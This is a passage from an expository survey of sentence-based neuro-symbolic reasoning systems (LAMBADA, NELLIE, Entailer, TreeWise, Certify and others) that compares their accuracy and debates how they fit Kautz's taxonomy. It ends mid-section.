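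Kazemi, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *LAMBADA*, dealt with the matching and assumed that the rules were available. Their system receives a short list of facts and rules in English, like those in the ProofWriter tests, and a statement to prove or disprove. An ordinary program runs the search and calls a language model for four small tasks:

- Fact Check picks the fact most relevant to the goal and judges whether it proves or contradicts the goal.
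- Rule Selection finds the rules whose conclusions match the goal.
- Goal Decomposition turns the conditions of a selected rule into new goals.
- Sign Agreement judges whether the rule's conclusion affirms or denies the goal.

In one example the goal is "Eric is nice". No fact proves or disproves it, so the program selects a rule about who is nice and tries to prove that Eric meets the rule's three conditions. If the rule concluded that people who meet them are not nice, the same proof would disprove the goal. The program tries short rules before long ones, and it returns "unknown" if no rule proves or disproves the goal within a fixed depth.

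Kazemi and colleagues compared LAMBADA with the forward Selection-Inference loop, using Google's PaLM model with 540 billion weights for both. On the ProofWriter questions with proofs of up to five steps, LAMBADA's accuracy was, in relative terms, 56% higher than the forward loop's and 44% higher than that of chain-of-thought prompting. It also made 11.8 times fewer calls to the model than the forward loop, which often repeated itself. When the forward loop missed a proof that existed, its five inferences were all different only 29% of the time. When the team prompted the model to write its chain of thought backwards, from the goal to the premises, the proofs got worse. Reasoning backwards therefore helped only when a separate program controlled the search.

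LAMBADA works only if its input includes every relevant rule and all the rules fit into one prompt. A collection of thousands of science sentences meets neither condition.

### NELLIE's three rules

NELLIE, a system by Weir and colleagues, does not need to be given rules about its subject. Its knowledge base is WorldTree, a collection of about 9,000 science sentences sorted into 81 tables. According to *From Models to Microtheories* (2024), WorldTree was meant to cover an entire elementary science syllabus and was expensive to build.

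The engine is a Prolog program, a backward chainer like the one that proved the armor example in formal notation, but whole sentences take the place of constants. The goal always has the form PROVE(h), where h is the sentence to prove. Weir and colleagues wrote three rules for reaching it, shown here with slightly simplified names:

```
1. PROVE(h) ⇐ RETRIEVE(h, f) ∧ ENTAILS(f, h)

2. PROVE(h) ⇐ GENERATE(h, f1, f2) ∧ ENTAILS([f1, f2], h)
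              ∧ PROVE(f1) ∧ PROVE(f2)

3. PROVE(h) ⇐ RETRIEVE(h, f1) ∧ GENERATE(h, f1, f2)
              ∧ ENTAILS([f1, f2], h) ∧ PROVE(f2)
```

RETRIEVE, GENERATE and ENTAILS each call neural networks. Rule 1 looks for a single stored sentence that implies h. Under rule 2, a language model splits h into two premises, an entailment model checks that they jointly imply h, and each premise becomes a new goal. Rule 3 takes the first premise directly from the store, so the model writes only the second, which becomes the only new goal. The engine tries rule 1 first and splits the goal only if that fails. Two premises per step are enough, because a proof that needs three can combine them in two steps.

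None of these rules contains any science. The language model in effect writes a new science rule each time it splits a goal, and the engine uses that rule only for that goal. The leaves of a finished proof match stored sentences, but the steps connecting them to the goal come from the model's weights. The proof is strictly grounded only if those steps add no knowledge, and whether they add any depends on the entailment models.

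Some premises are specific to one question. For example, one test question states that the snowshoe hare has brown fur in summer and white fur in winter, then asks why shedding fur is an advantage. The program therefore adds the text of each question, except its last sentence, to the retrieved facts.

Because the engine can only prove statements, a separate model first rewrites each option of a multiple-choice question as a statement. NELLIE then searches for proofs of all the options and chooses the one with the highest-scoring proof.

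### Weak unification and the score of a proof

Rule 1 matches a goal to a stored sentence without requiring identical wording, so one about influenza can prove a goal about the flu. This is weak unification, in which every match has a score for how well the two statements agree. Weir and colleagues took the idea from NLProlog, a 2019 system that compares learned representations of symbols. In NELLIE, the score is an entailment model's confidence that the stored sentence implies the goal.

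Entailment has a direction, unlike similarity of meaning. "A suit of armor is made of steel" should support "a suit of armor is made of metal", but not the reverse.

This flexibility makes the search require more computation. Exact matching rules out most pairs of statements immediately, but under weak unification any two sentences match to some degree, so the engine might have to compare its goal with every sentence in the store at each step. The retriever therefore limits the comparison to 15 sentences.

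For a goal h that the engine splits into f₁ and f₂, the score is:

score(h) = min(score(f₁), score(f₂), e(f₁, f₂ ⇒ h))

Here e is the lowest confidence that the entailment models assign to the step from f₁ and f₂ to h. A proof is thus as strong as its weakest step, as in NLProofS. Using the minimum also saves time. Further steps can never raise the score, so the engine abandons a branch as soon as its score is no higher than that of the best proof found so far.

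Several networks act as filters, and a candidate step must pass all of them. Two check whether the premises imply the goal, and a third rates each generated premise as true or false using what it learned in training. A score below a cutoff counts as a failure. Weir and colleagues give the cutoff as 0.5 in the body of the paper and 0.7 in the appendix. They tuned the settings in about 300 trials and found that the cutoff was one of the two settings that mattered most. A low cutoff let through too many bad proofs, while a high one left no proofs.

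### The armor proof, backwards

Take the four sentences from the forward example: a suit of armor is made of steel, steel is a metal, metals conduct electricity, and knights polished their armor. With invented scores and a cutoff of 0.7, NELLIE's search could run like this:

```
Goal: A suit of armor conducts electricity.
  Rule 1  No stored sentence implies the goal by itself.
  Rule 3  Retrieve:  Metals conduct electricity.
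          Generate:  A suit of armor is made of metal.
          Do these two imply the goal?                   0.9

New goal: A suit of armor is made of metal.
  Rule 1  Retrieve:  A suit of armor is made of steel.
          Does this imply the new goal?                  0.8

Score of the proof: min(0.9, 0.8) = 0.8
```

The proof never uses the sentence "steel is a metal", because the entailment model supplied that knowledge when it matched steel to metal. If the model had instead scored this match 0.6, Rule 1 would have failed, and the engine would have split the new goal into "a suit of armor is made of steel" and "steel is a metal", which are both in the store. If the step from these two sentences to the new goal scored 0.95, the whole proof would score 0.9. This longer proof scores higher and is more complete, but NELLIE's published algorithm would not search for it after the 0.8 match,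 because it splits a goal only when no stored sentence matches.

The store matters most for rejecting wrong options. If a wrong option is a wooden table, the model can split "a wooden table conducts electricity" into "a wooden table is made of wood" and "wood conducts electricity". This step is valid because the conclusion would follow if both premises were true. But no sentence in the store implies that wood conducts electricity, so the proof fails.

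### Steering the search towards stored sentences

A true statement usually has many good explanations, and most of them use premises that the store doesn't contain. For example, the armor's conductivity also follows from the behavior of electrons in steel, but that explanation is useless if no stored sentence mentions electrons. Weir and colleagues estimate that NELLIE must consider hundreds or thousands of splits to find a proof based entirely on stored sentences.

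For each goal it has to split, the system generates 120 candidate pairs of premises. The model writes both premises freely in 40 of them and starts from retrieved sentences in another 40, as in rule 3. For the other 40, it receives a sentence template to imitate, such as "… is a kind of …" or "… made of …". Weir and colleagues collected 150 of these templates from WorldTree's tables. The system chooses templates by finding the ten training questions that share the most wording with the goal and using the templates of the facts that support their answers.

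After removing duplicates, the program has about 100 candidate pairs of premises. It checks whether both premises of each pair already match stored sentences before exploring any of them further. The search ends after 180 seconds per answer option, at a depth of five splits, or when it has found ten proofs.

Starting from retrieved sentences helped more than the templates. Removing this step lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points, while removing the templates lowered it by 1 to 1.5. Using a smaller model to split goals lowered accuracy by more than 5 points, and using weaker versions of the two-premise entailment check lowered it by 3 to 7. The largest drop, over 10 points, came from using a different model to turn answer options into statements. That model tended to write a true statement even when the option was wrong, so the engine found a good proof for a wrong answer.

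### Entailer: stopping at the model's own beliefs

In *Entailer* (2022), Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark use the same kind of backward search without a stored collection of sentences. Their system ends a branch at a premise that the language model itself rates as true. They define a model's belief as a statement to which the model answers "yes" when asked whether it is true.

A single network, a version of T5 with 11 billion weights, generates premises for a statement, rates how likely a statement is to be true, and rates whether the premises imply the statement. A proof's score is the product of its premises' scores and the rating of whether they imply the statement. Each statement also has a direct score, the network's rating of its truth without any proof, and its overall score is the higher of the direct score and the proof's score. The program keeps a split into premises only if it raises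 the overall score.

Tafjord and colleagues give a suit of armor as an example where this helps. The model gave an uncertain answer on whether armor conducts electricity but was confident that armor is made of metal and that metals conduct. If the direct score is 0.6, the premises score 0.95 and 0.98, and the step scores 0.97, the proof scores 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.97, or about 0.90. This beats the direct score, so the program keeps the proof. To improve it further, the program would need a proof of "armor is made of metal" that scores above 0.95. A proof with premises at 0.96 and 0.99 and a step at 0.98 would score only 0.93, so the search would stop there. Each extra step multiplies the score by another number below 1, so the product favors short proofs more than NELLIE's minimum does.

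On OpenBookQA, the science questions that accompany the open book of facts, Entailer's proofs led to the right answer 75.2% of the time, as often as the direct scores did. But the proofs also explain the answers, and annotators judged that the conclusion clearly followed from the premises in over 70% of the one-step proofs, compared with 34% of another question-answering system's explanations.

Such a proof shows what the model accepts as true, which may be false. In one invented dialog, the system concludes that a magnet attracts a penny because pennies are made of copper and copper is magnetic. NELLIE's engine could complete that proof only if its entailment model wrongly matched "copper is magnetic" to some stored sentence.

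### Accuracy, with and without the store

Weir and colleagues tested both systems on two sets of multiple-choice science questions, the ones behind EntailmentBank's proof trees and the ones from WorldTree. They also trained a smaller Entailer with 3 billion weights, the same size as the model that splits goals in NELLIE. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| System | Source of the final premises | EntailmentBank questions | WorldTree questions |
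|---|---|---|---|
| NELLIE | stored sentences | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Entailer, 3 billion weights, up to 3 levels | the model | 48.7 | 45.2 |
| Entailer, 3 billion weights, 1 level | the model | 64.9 | 47.7 |
| Entailer, 11 billion weights, up to 3 levels | the model | 73.2 | 73.2 |
| Entailer, 11 billion weights, 1 level | the model | 71.1 | 74.1 |

NELLIE came within 2 to 3 points of the much larger Entailer, although it had to trace every proof to the store. On EntailmentBank questions, it beat the small Entailer by almost 23 points when that model built deep proofs, but by only 6.5 points when it used a single split. The small Entailer probably did worse with deep proofs because a small model is a poor judge of its own premises, so each level adds errors. On WorldTree questions, NELLIE led by more than 23 points in both cases.

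Weir and colleagues next tested whether NELLIE improves when people add sentences to its store, as McCarthy had hoped in 1959 that his Advice Taker would. WorldTree lacks many of the common-knowledge facts that OpenBookQA questions require, such as that a suit of armor is made of metal. Adding these facts raised accuracy by 11 to 12 points without retraining, and the share of correct statements for which NELLIE found a proof rose by 9 to 12 points.

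This is a favorable case for adding knowledge because the added sentences came from the data set itself, whose makers had linked one to each question. The added sentences were therefore often certain to include the missing premise. Someone adding sentences for unknown future questions would have to guess which facts those questions will require.

### Missing proofs and bad proofs

Weir and colleagues classified 136 wrong answers to EntailmentBank questions. The most common cause by far was that NELLIE found no proof of the correct option. Sometimes it instead found a proof of a wrong option built from true stored sentences.

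In the first, a member of a class inherits a property that not all members have. The textbook example is inferring that penguins can fly from "penguins are birds" and "birds can fly". NELLIE proved in this way that planting a tree harms an ecosystem, because planting trees is a human activity and human activity can harm an ecosystem. A programmer could make the same mistake in formal notation by writing Flies(X) ⇐ Bird(X), but the error would then be visible in a stored rule, which somebody could correct. In NELLIE the stored sentence is acceptable English, and the error lies in how the model applies it. Entailer made similar errors, such as concluding that strawberries often have seeds inside because fruits do.

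The second kind is semantic drift, in which the meaning shifts between steps. One proof concluded that cutting wood with a saw requires light. Its premises were that a saw is used for cutting wood and that "saw requires light", which the entailment model matched to the stored fact "seeing requires light". The model apparently treated "saw" as the past tense of "see". Constants in a formal knowledge base can't drift this way, because a careful programmer would give the tool and the verb different names.

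Correct answers can also rest on bad proofs. Weir and colleagues read 50 of the proofs behind NELLIE's correct answers and found 39 fully acceptable. Most of the other 11 left something out at one step. If the sample is representative, NELLIE gave both a correct answer and a sound proof for about 56% of the questions, plus or minus roughly ten percentage points because the sample is small.

### TreeWise: from a science collection to Wikipedia

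NELLIE's rule 3 assumes that a retrieved item can serve as a premise unchanged. This works for "metals conduct electricity" but not for a Wikipedia paragraph, which may contain ten facts, nine of them irrelevant. In *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, Weir and colleagues presented TreeWise, a successor to NELLIE that handles such text.

TreeWise searches Wikipedia in 100-word passages and retrieves up to 30 for each goal. If none of them implies the goal, a language model writes short statements that follow from the passages and might help to prove the goal. This is a step of forward chaining inside a backward search. A second set of prompts then splits the goal into premises, using these statements where possible. A split may have more than two premises.

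NELLIE often tried to prove the same goal again in different words, so TreeWise compares the goals' embeddings and treats two goals as one if their cosine similarity is 0.9 or more. TreeWise also prompts ChatGPT to do most of the jobs that NELLIE gave to specially trained models, which makes the system easier to apply to a new subject.

The biggest change was a stricter check on splits. The team scored 1,000 splits proposed by ChatGPT and GPT-4 and found only 27% good enough. In ten scored examples about the suit of armor, "armor is made of metal" with "metal conducts electricity" got 5 out of 5. "Armor is made of iron" with "iron is a metal" got 2 because neither premise mentions conducting. A pair whose second premise was "a suit of armor conducts electricity" also got 2 because that premise restates the conclusion.

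GPT-4 could apply this standard reasonably well, but it was too slow and expensive for a search that makes hundreds of such checks per question. The team therefore used GPT-4 to label about 24,000 splits for each type of question and trained smaller models on the labels to do the checks. The next table shows the percentage of correct answers with and without these new checkers, and for two simpler methods that use them only to choose among finished proofs.

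| System | Science questions, WorldTree as store | Science questions, Wikipedia as store | HotpotQA questions, Wikipedia as store |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeWise, new checkers | 79.2 | 73.2 | 51.3 |
| TreeWise, older checkers | 72.8 | 69.0 | 46.1 |
| Whole proof in one pass | 68.7 | 57.6 | 48.5 |
| Proof step by step, no search | 66.4 | 56.8 | 47.5 |

The science questions are the EntailmentBank ones, so the first column can be compared with NELLIE's 71.4%. With the older checkers, TreeWise scored only slightly higher, at 72.8%, so most of its gain over NELLIE came from the newer checkers rejecting more bad splits. The systematic search helped when the store was less tidy. Moving from WorldTree to Wikipedia lowered TreeWise's score by 6 points and the scores of the two simpler methods by about 10 or 11.

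TreeWise's advantage nearly disappears on HotpotQA, whose questions about people, films and places require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The step-by-step method with the older checkers got 49.4%, 2 points less than TreeWise's best result, a difference of about 8 of the 419 questions.

The team also reports higher quality scores for TreeWise's proofs, but these scores are weaker evidence because GPT-4 assigned them using the same standard it had used to label the training data.

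### Successors in 2026

NELLIE and TreeWise can only check proposed statements, so they need answer options. Their sentences have no variables, so the engine can't start from a question like "which drink?" and fill in the answer. *Goal-Oriented Reasoning for RAG-based Memory in Conversational Agentic LLM Systems* (Liang, Toroghi and colleagues, 2026) restores variables for an assistant that searches the record of its past conversations.

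In their example, a user named Alice asks what drink she should try at the café she visited last week. Their system, GOAL-MEM, turns the request into goals such as "(x: drink) contains (y: flavor)", where the relation and the types are ordinary English. It searches the memory separately for each goal. A remembered sentence about a Kyoto Latte with matcha powder matches if it passes three checks, all by a language model:

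- The values must fit the types, so a latte must be a drink.
- They must agree with earlier choices, so "matcha powder" can stand for "matcha" but not for "strawberry".
- The remembered sentence must imply the completed goal.

If nothing matches a goal, the system works out what else would prove it and searches again. Liang and colleagues report that the system outperformed eight other memory systems across two data sets, particularly on questions that require combining several memories. As in NELLIE, a model judges whether two phrases match, so the variables restore the structure of a logical proof but not its exactness.

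*Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (Zhang and Sun, 2026) addresses NELLIE's most common failure, failing to find a proof. When NELLIE finds no proof of any option, it gives no answer and doesn't report which fact was missing. Zhang and Sun's system, Certify, first has a language model break the question into the facts it requires, such as both release dates for a question about which of two films came out first. It then searches for each fact separately and has a model judge whether a retrieved passage states it. For facts about a named person or thing, it also checks that the passage is about the right one and not another with a similar name.

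The last step is ordinary forward chaining over Horn clauses and uses no neural network. If the facts found are enough to derive the answer, Certify returns a minimal set of passages that supports the derivation, meaning that removing any one of them would break it. Otherwise it gives no answer and reports which fact is missing.

Zhang and Sun tested this by pairing each question with a copy for which they had deleted the decisive evidence from the collection. Certify identified the deleted fact in 87.6% of the cases where it could be traced. When the evidence was available, answers based on the passages Certify selected were correct 80% of the time, compared with 57% for answers based on everything retrieved. The Horn-clause step is exact, but its guarantee holds only if the list of required facts and the links to passages are correct, and in ordinary use language models supply both.

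## Whether the design counts as neuro-symbolic

Certify hands its last step to a program that applies Horn clauses exactly. Most sentence-based systems leave every inference to a language model, and Yang and colleagues argue that even these count as neuro-symbolic. Their argument has three steps:

1. Neuro-symbolic methods retrieve symbolic knowledge and reason over what they have retrieved.
2. Sentence-based systems follow the same pattern, except that they retrieve sentences.
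3. Because the two designs are so similar, sentence-based systems are neuro-symbolic too. They use no symbolic representation and, so far, only neural components, so they form a new type beside the six in *The Third AI Summer*, a 2022 article by the computer scientist Henry Kautz.

Yang and colleagues cautiously write that the systems "could be seen as" a new type. Each step of their argument is open to objection.

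Only some neuro-symbolic methods retrieve knowledge and then reason over it. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that plays the board game Go, is a standard example of the field, and it searches through possible moves without retrieving any knowledge. The expert system MYCIN found the rules that applied to a patient and reasoned over them, but it had no neural network. The symbolic half of a neuro-symbolic system may therefore retrieve and reason in this way. A sentence-based system that does so resembles an expert system, but that does not show that it combines symbols with neural networks.

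The claim about sentence-based systems is too broad. The eleven papers that Yang and colleagues cite for it include those on Entailer, which stores no sentences, and on ProofWriter and Selection-Inference, which choose from sentences supplied with each question.

The conclusion is hard to reconcile with the survey's description of the field. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues call neuro-symbolic computing a hybrid whose symbolic part is basically a formal logic or a knowledge graph (a network of entities joined by named relations). Sentence-based systems have neither. The argument works only if "symbolic" means reasoning step by step from explicit statements, whatever their notation. That reading is possible, but a seventh type is needed only if these systems fit none of the existing six.

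### Kautz's six types

Kautz sorted systems by how their neural and symbolic parts connect. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) presents his types as a scale of increasingly mature integration.

| Type | How the parts connect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Symbols go in, a neural network processes them as numbers, and symbols come out. | A language model |
| 2 | A symbolic program calls a neural network as a subroutine. | AlphaGo, whose search program uses networks to judge positions |
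| 3 | A network turns raw input into symbols, and a symbolic program reasons over them. | A program that lists the objects in a picture and then answers questions about them |
| 4 | Symbolic rules shape the training of a network. | RuleTaker, which learned from answers that an inference program had derived |
| 5 | Rules become part of a network's training objective and weights. | Logic Tensor Networks, which training penalizes for breaking logical rules |
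| 6 | A neural system calls a symbolic reasoner as part of its own work. | None, in Kautz's view at the time |

The boundaries between types are uncertain. *Neuro Symbolic Taxonomies*, a set of teaching slides from Arizona State University, raises the question of whether using rules to produce training examples, as RuleTaker does, is neuro-symbolic at all, and the possibility that type 6 is only a special case of type 3. In *Neuro-Symbolic Architectures*, Bougzime, Jabbar and colleagues (2025) added an architecture in which networks exchange information through a symbolic component, and split type 5 into subtypes. They describe these additions as analytical refinements, not a consensus. A proposal for a seventh type is likewise a suggestion about where to draw lines, and its value depends on whether it separates systems that differ in some important way.

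### Six systems compared

Bougzime and colleagues also wrote the types as formulas, which help to sort the harder cases. Let f be a neural network, g a symbolic program, x the input, y the output and z whatever one part passes to the other:

```
Type 1   y = f(x)
Type 2   y = g(x, f(z))
Type 3   z(t+1) = f(x, y(t))      y(t+1) = g(z(t+1))
Type 6   y = f(x, g(z))
```

In type 2, the symbolic program produces the output using the network's result. In type 6, the network produces the output using the symbolic program's result. In type 3, the two alternate, and t counts the rounds. For each system below, the important question is how much of the computation g performs.

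A language model can answer from memory, without a knowledge base, whether a suit of armor conducts electricity. There is no g, so this is type 1 in Kautz's scheme. The scheme therefore includes every chatbot, and being included does little to distinguish a design. The Arizona State University course mostly leaves type 1 out.

Many question-answering products search a collection once, add the passages they find to the prompt and let the model answer. Here g looks up text but infers nothing, so the system is still type 1 with a longer input. Bougzime and colleagues relate such methods to Kautz's types only when they include explicit symbolic components, constraints or reasoning mechanisms, and a search over plain passages does not obviously meet that condition.

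Selection-Inference has the alternating form of type 3, but its g is a very simple program that keeps the state and counts the rounds without performing any inference.

Creswell and Shanahan's later version has a better claim to being neuro-symbolic, because its program runs a beam search guided by a neural value function. According to *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (2026), AlphaGo divides the work similarly, with networks guiding a Monte Carlo tree search that samples sequences of moves and concentrates on the promising ones. The later version therefore fits type 2, as do many of the systems that Yang and colleagues describe as purely neural. Of the 15 proof-generating methods in their comparison, 12 search for premises, ten selectively and two exhaustively. That count is generous, because it includes Selection-Inference, which runs a fixed loop, but most of these searches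 need a conventional program to run them.

**NELLIE.** NELLIE is a clear case of type 2, which the Rulemapping paper, a case study on judging online hate speech, defines as a symbolic system that breaks a problem down and delegates narrow tasks to neural modules. NELLIE's Prolog engine does both. Some related legal systems also use fixed structures that experts wrote, and in one of them language models turn text into formal facts for a Prolog program. In NELLIE, the engine only controls the order of the search and combines the scores, while the neural networks decide what follows from what, so the symbolic part does less of the reasoning than the use of Prolog suggests.

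**A model that translates for a solver.** Some systems have a language model translate a question into formulas and let a logic program compute the answer. This is type 3, and g does all the inference. Nobody disputes that these systems are neuro-symbolic. Xu, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition*, describe neuro-symbolic language processing as the combination of language models with formal logical solvers. That narrower usage excludes Selection-Inference and makes NELLIE a borderline case.

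**A coding agent with tools** is a language model that can run programs, read their results and decide what to do next. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, a tutorial on language models and solvers, Szeider (2026) calls such tool use "the neurosymbolic bridge". In one example, a user asks for the shortest tour of Austria's nine province capitals. The agent writes the problem as formal constraints and calls a solver, which returns a 1,564 km route marked as optimal.

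This has the form of type 6, which Kautz thought no system had reached. The University of Virginia's *Neurosymbolic Reasoning* page, which lists Kautz's papers, now describes the subject as giving language models the ability to use formal reasoning tools. But many agents mostly use other tools, such as text search or a file editor, and in those cases g does no more reasoning than in the single-retrieval case.

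### What a seventh type could contain

In the remaining systems, neural networks choose the sentences, draw the conclusions and decide when to stop. The original Selection-Inference comes close, since its program only does the bookkeeping. A closer fit would be a present-day agent that searches a folder of notes, writes its conclusions into the same folder and continues until it decides the question is settled.

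Such an agent is not quite Kautz's type 1, because its knowledge is in a store that people can read and correct. His types are based on how a system's neural and symbolic parts connect, not on where it keeps its knowledge. A seventh type could cover systems with this kind of store, though it would be much smaller than the class Yang and colleagues had in mind.

An older label, "unified hybrid", is also available. It comes from a 1999 classification by McGarry, Wermter and MacIntyre, which *Hybridization Beyond Modularity* (Schmid, 2026) revives. Unified hybrid systems do all their processing inside a neural network, including functions that rule-based programs usually perform, so they need no separate symbolic module. A language model that takes over the work of an inference engine fits this description well. Schmid excludes systems made of separate interacting parts from his taxonomy because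 he regards modularity as a design principle of any complex AI system. On that view, a system could be hybrid because a network does an inference engine's job, but not because it divides the work between a selection model and an inference model.

### Whether a sentence is a symbol

Yang and colleagues say that the sentence-based design avoids "any symbolic representation". Kautz's scheme implies otherwise, since it classes a language model as type 1 because its input and output are symbols. Bougzime and colleagues also give words as an example of symbolic tokens.

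Sentences share important properties with formulas. They consist of discrete units from a limited vocabulary, which people can recombine to say new things. Replacing "steel" with "copper" in "steel is a metal" produces a different statement with a predictable meaning. People can also store, exactly copy or delete a single sentence in a knowledge base, which is hard to do with a single fact in a network's weights.

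But sentences lack a fixed formal meaning and fixed rules of inference. The Horn-clause engine compares the shapes of formulas, so any correct implementation finds the same matches. No such procedure settles what follows from "birds can fly", which might mean that all, most or only some birds can, so a person or a language model has to interpret it.

Some accepted neuro-symbolic systems are also loose about meaning. *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (Sinha, Premsri and colleagues, 2025) compares general-purpose tools for building such systems. Many use classical formal logic, with well-defined rules for syntax and meaning, but DomiKnowS uses a logic-like notation without a predefined formal meaning. It still converts its constraints into an optimization problem for a conventional solver, so the form of each constraint determines what the solver does with it. In the sentence-based systems, the form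 of one sentence does not determine the next in this way.

Experiments show the errors this can cause. Yang and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Richardson and Sabharwal in which language models were often fooled when the statement in question appeared word for word inside a rule. The models also had trouble connecting the variables in a rule's condition with those in its conclusion. Another study from that year, by Sanyal and colleagues, found that small logical edits and equivalent reformulations led models astray. A Horn-clause engine would not make these errors. For example, it does not treat a formula inside an unproved condition as a fact. Language models have improved greatly since then, so such errors are less common, but no rule prevents them.

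Whether the design counts as neuro-symbolic depends on which part of the system is considered. For the program around the model, a stored sentence is a symbol in the full sense because the program can copy it without interpreting it, but the model has to interpret the sentence as text. Creswell and Shanahan's program can therefore guarantee that a reasoning trace is connected, but not that it is valid.

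### Whether ordinary program code is enough

If a program that only handles sentences as units contributes something symbolic, the same might be true of any code around a language model. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has argued for neuro-symbolic AI for decades, took that view of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026). He pointed to a 3,167-line kernel in the agent's leaked source code that consists largely of one if-then conditional, with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting, inside a deterministic loop. He considered this classical symbolic AI and wrote that Claude Code is "better because it is neurosymbolic". He also counts a language model running code as neuro-symbolic, because the code then does an important part of the work.

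Critics replied that none of this was new. One reader wrote under the post that conventional code had surrounded language models almost from the start, since simple string matching had already screened the output of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. A similar remark on Backlist, a site that collects posts from the social network X, dates tool use at least as far back as WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI model that searched the web. Other readers found the neuro-symbolic label too broad, because it would then also cover the password check when someone logs in to ChatGPT.

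Marcus has been more cautious elsewhere. In a footnote to *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) leave open whether connecting a Python interpreter counts in the same way as connecting a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a logical formula can be true. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a catalogue of thirteen ways to couple language models with rules, classifies workflow patterns for agents as software engineering and places systems that translate problems for a solver between software engineering and neuro-symbolic research.

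The history of expert systems is a reason to side with the critics about the if-then code. MYCIN's rules were also if-then statements, but they were stored in a knowledge base, and a separate engine could combine them in new ways. A conditional with 486 branch points is more like the function in which the first version of DENDRAL stored atomic weights. The conditional may be useful code, but it isn't a store of knowledge that a program reasons over.

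Running code is a better candidate for neuro-symbolic reasoning. When an agent writes a program and an interpreter executes it, the result depends on the exact rules the interpreter follows. If the program is a set of constraints and the interpreter is a solver, the result is a logical inference in the strict sense.

Marcus doesn't test his causal claim by comparing Claude Code with a version that lacks the kernel. Controlled comparisons give better evidence, such as a robotics study that Marcus later reported in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*. On a task with three blocks, a neuro-symbolic robot controller succeeded 95% of the time, against 34% for the best neural model that turned images and instructions directly into movements. On an unfamiliar version with four blocks, it succeeded 78% of the time and the neural models always failed. Szeider reports that a coding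 agent solved all 101 problems of a constraint-solving benchmark, compared with about 70% for the best fixed workflow, and attributes the gain to the feedback the agent got from running its programs. Both results favor systems in which exact computation feeds back into the neural part, but they provide little evidence about if-then code that only chooses which step runs next.

### What the label leads a reader to expect

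The label matters mainly because people associate it with guarantees. Belle and Marcus list the lack of guarantees as a critical weakness of purely neural models, which may produce outputs that violate known constraints. A hospital that buys a "neuro-symbolic" system to check prescriptions could reasonably assume that the system can't break a rule in its knowledge base.

But the label alone does not justify that assumption, even for types that everyone accepts. Belle and Marcus concede that a network may disobey rules after training even though they were part of its training objective, as in type 5. What a reader can count on depends on which component performs each step:

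| System | What the program guarantees | What depends on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model answering from memory | Nothing about the answer | The whole answer |
| One retrieval, then an answer | Which passages the model received | Whether it used them and reasoned correctly |
| Selection-Inference | Every premise comes from the state | Whether each conclusion follows |
| NELLIE | Every leaf of a proof has a matching stored sentence, by the models' scores | Whether the matches and the splits are sound |
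| Model translating for a solver | The answer follows from the formulas | Whether the formulas say what the text says |
| Coding agent with a solver | The solver's result is correct for the problem it received | Whether the agent calls the solver, states the problem correctly and reports the result accurately |

The table assumes that the conventional programs have no bugs. In the tour of Austria, the solver guarantees that no shorter route exists for the distances in the agent's program. If the agent had copied one distance wrongly, the route would still be the shortest for those distances, but it might not be the shortest in reality.

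Yang and colleagues expect the sentence-based design to be easier to interpret than a single neural network because it proceeds in steps, and easier to control because it reasons from a given knowledge base. They also expect less catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old knowledge while learning something new, because the knowledge is in an explicit store. These benefits are plausible, but none of them ensures that an inference is correct. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this in their list of open problems, noting that neural reasoners, unlike symbolic ones, depend on their training data and are vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

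Belle and Marcus describe an unsettled debate over whether the numbers in neuro-symbolic systems should represent degrees of truth, as in fuzzy logic, or probabilities. NELLIE and Entailer differ in a similar way. NELLIE takes the minimum of the scores of a proof's parts, which is how fuzzy logic usually treats "and", while Entailer multiplies them, which is right for probabilities if the parts are independent. Neither score measures how often proofs with that score are correct, and someone would have to check a large sample of them to find out.

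## What sentences gain over formal notation

In their survey, Yang and colleagues argue for storing knowledge as sentences by listing five weaknesses of formal systems: they are brittle, they face the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, they fail to recognize synonyms, they cannot take in raw text, and they are misled by errors in their data. The survey cites earlier studies suggesting that language models cope better with such problems, but it does not test a sentence-based system against a formal one. Its criticisms are also aimed at formulas that people write by hand. Language models can now write formulas too, so an advantage of sentences matters less if a knowledge base that a model has translated into formulas shares it.

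### Knowledge without hand-coding

A system that stores sentences can use a textbook without translating it into formal notation. Nobody has to decide beforehand whether "metals conduct electricity" describes materials or objects. Yang and colleagues expect programs to gather rules from the web automatically.

*The Semantic Ladder* (Vogt, 2026) illustrates the work that sentences save in scientific databases. In the standard vocabulary for biomedical investigations, the sentence "Specimen X has a mass of 4.96 grams" becomes a small network with separate entries for the specimen, its mass, the unit and the number, and some of the links mean little on their own. Vogt calls the underlying problem premature formalization, because contributors must commit to a model of their data before anyone knows how others will use it.

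The saving is only partial, because somebody still has to choose and check the sentences, which made even NELLIE's plain-English WorldTree collection expensive.

Formulas no longer have to be coded by hand either. In *NeSy-RAG*, Gann and Gertz (2026) have a language model write a Prolog program for each relevant passage retrieved, and only 2.2% of their test runs failed because of invalid code. But only a knowledge base of sentences keeps the original wording, which a better model can reinterpret later, whereas a translation fixes one interpretation when it is stored.

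### Different words for the same thing

Weak unification lets a sentence about influenza prove a claim about the flu without a rule that links the two names. Autoformalization, in which a language model translates text into formulas for a solver, can also work without this rule if the model translates both words to the same constant, which the solver then matches exactly.

Both designs rely on a model's judgment that two expressions mean the same thing. Translating into formal notation records that judgment in the formulas, where a person can check it once, but a missed synonym breaks every proof that depends on it. A sentence-based system judges each pair as it comes up, so it can handle unforeseen wordings, such as a user's "the grippe" for flu. It can also wrongly accept a pair, as NELLIE did when it matched "saw requires light" to a fact about seeing.

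A language model also copes with misspellings that would stop a Horn-clause engine. This tolerance is a disadvantage when a stored sentence is unusual but correct, because the model may treat it as a similar, more familiar one.

### Context and nuance

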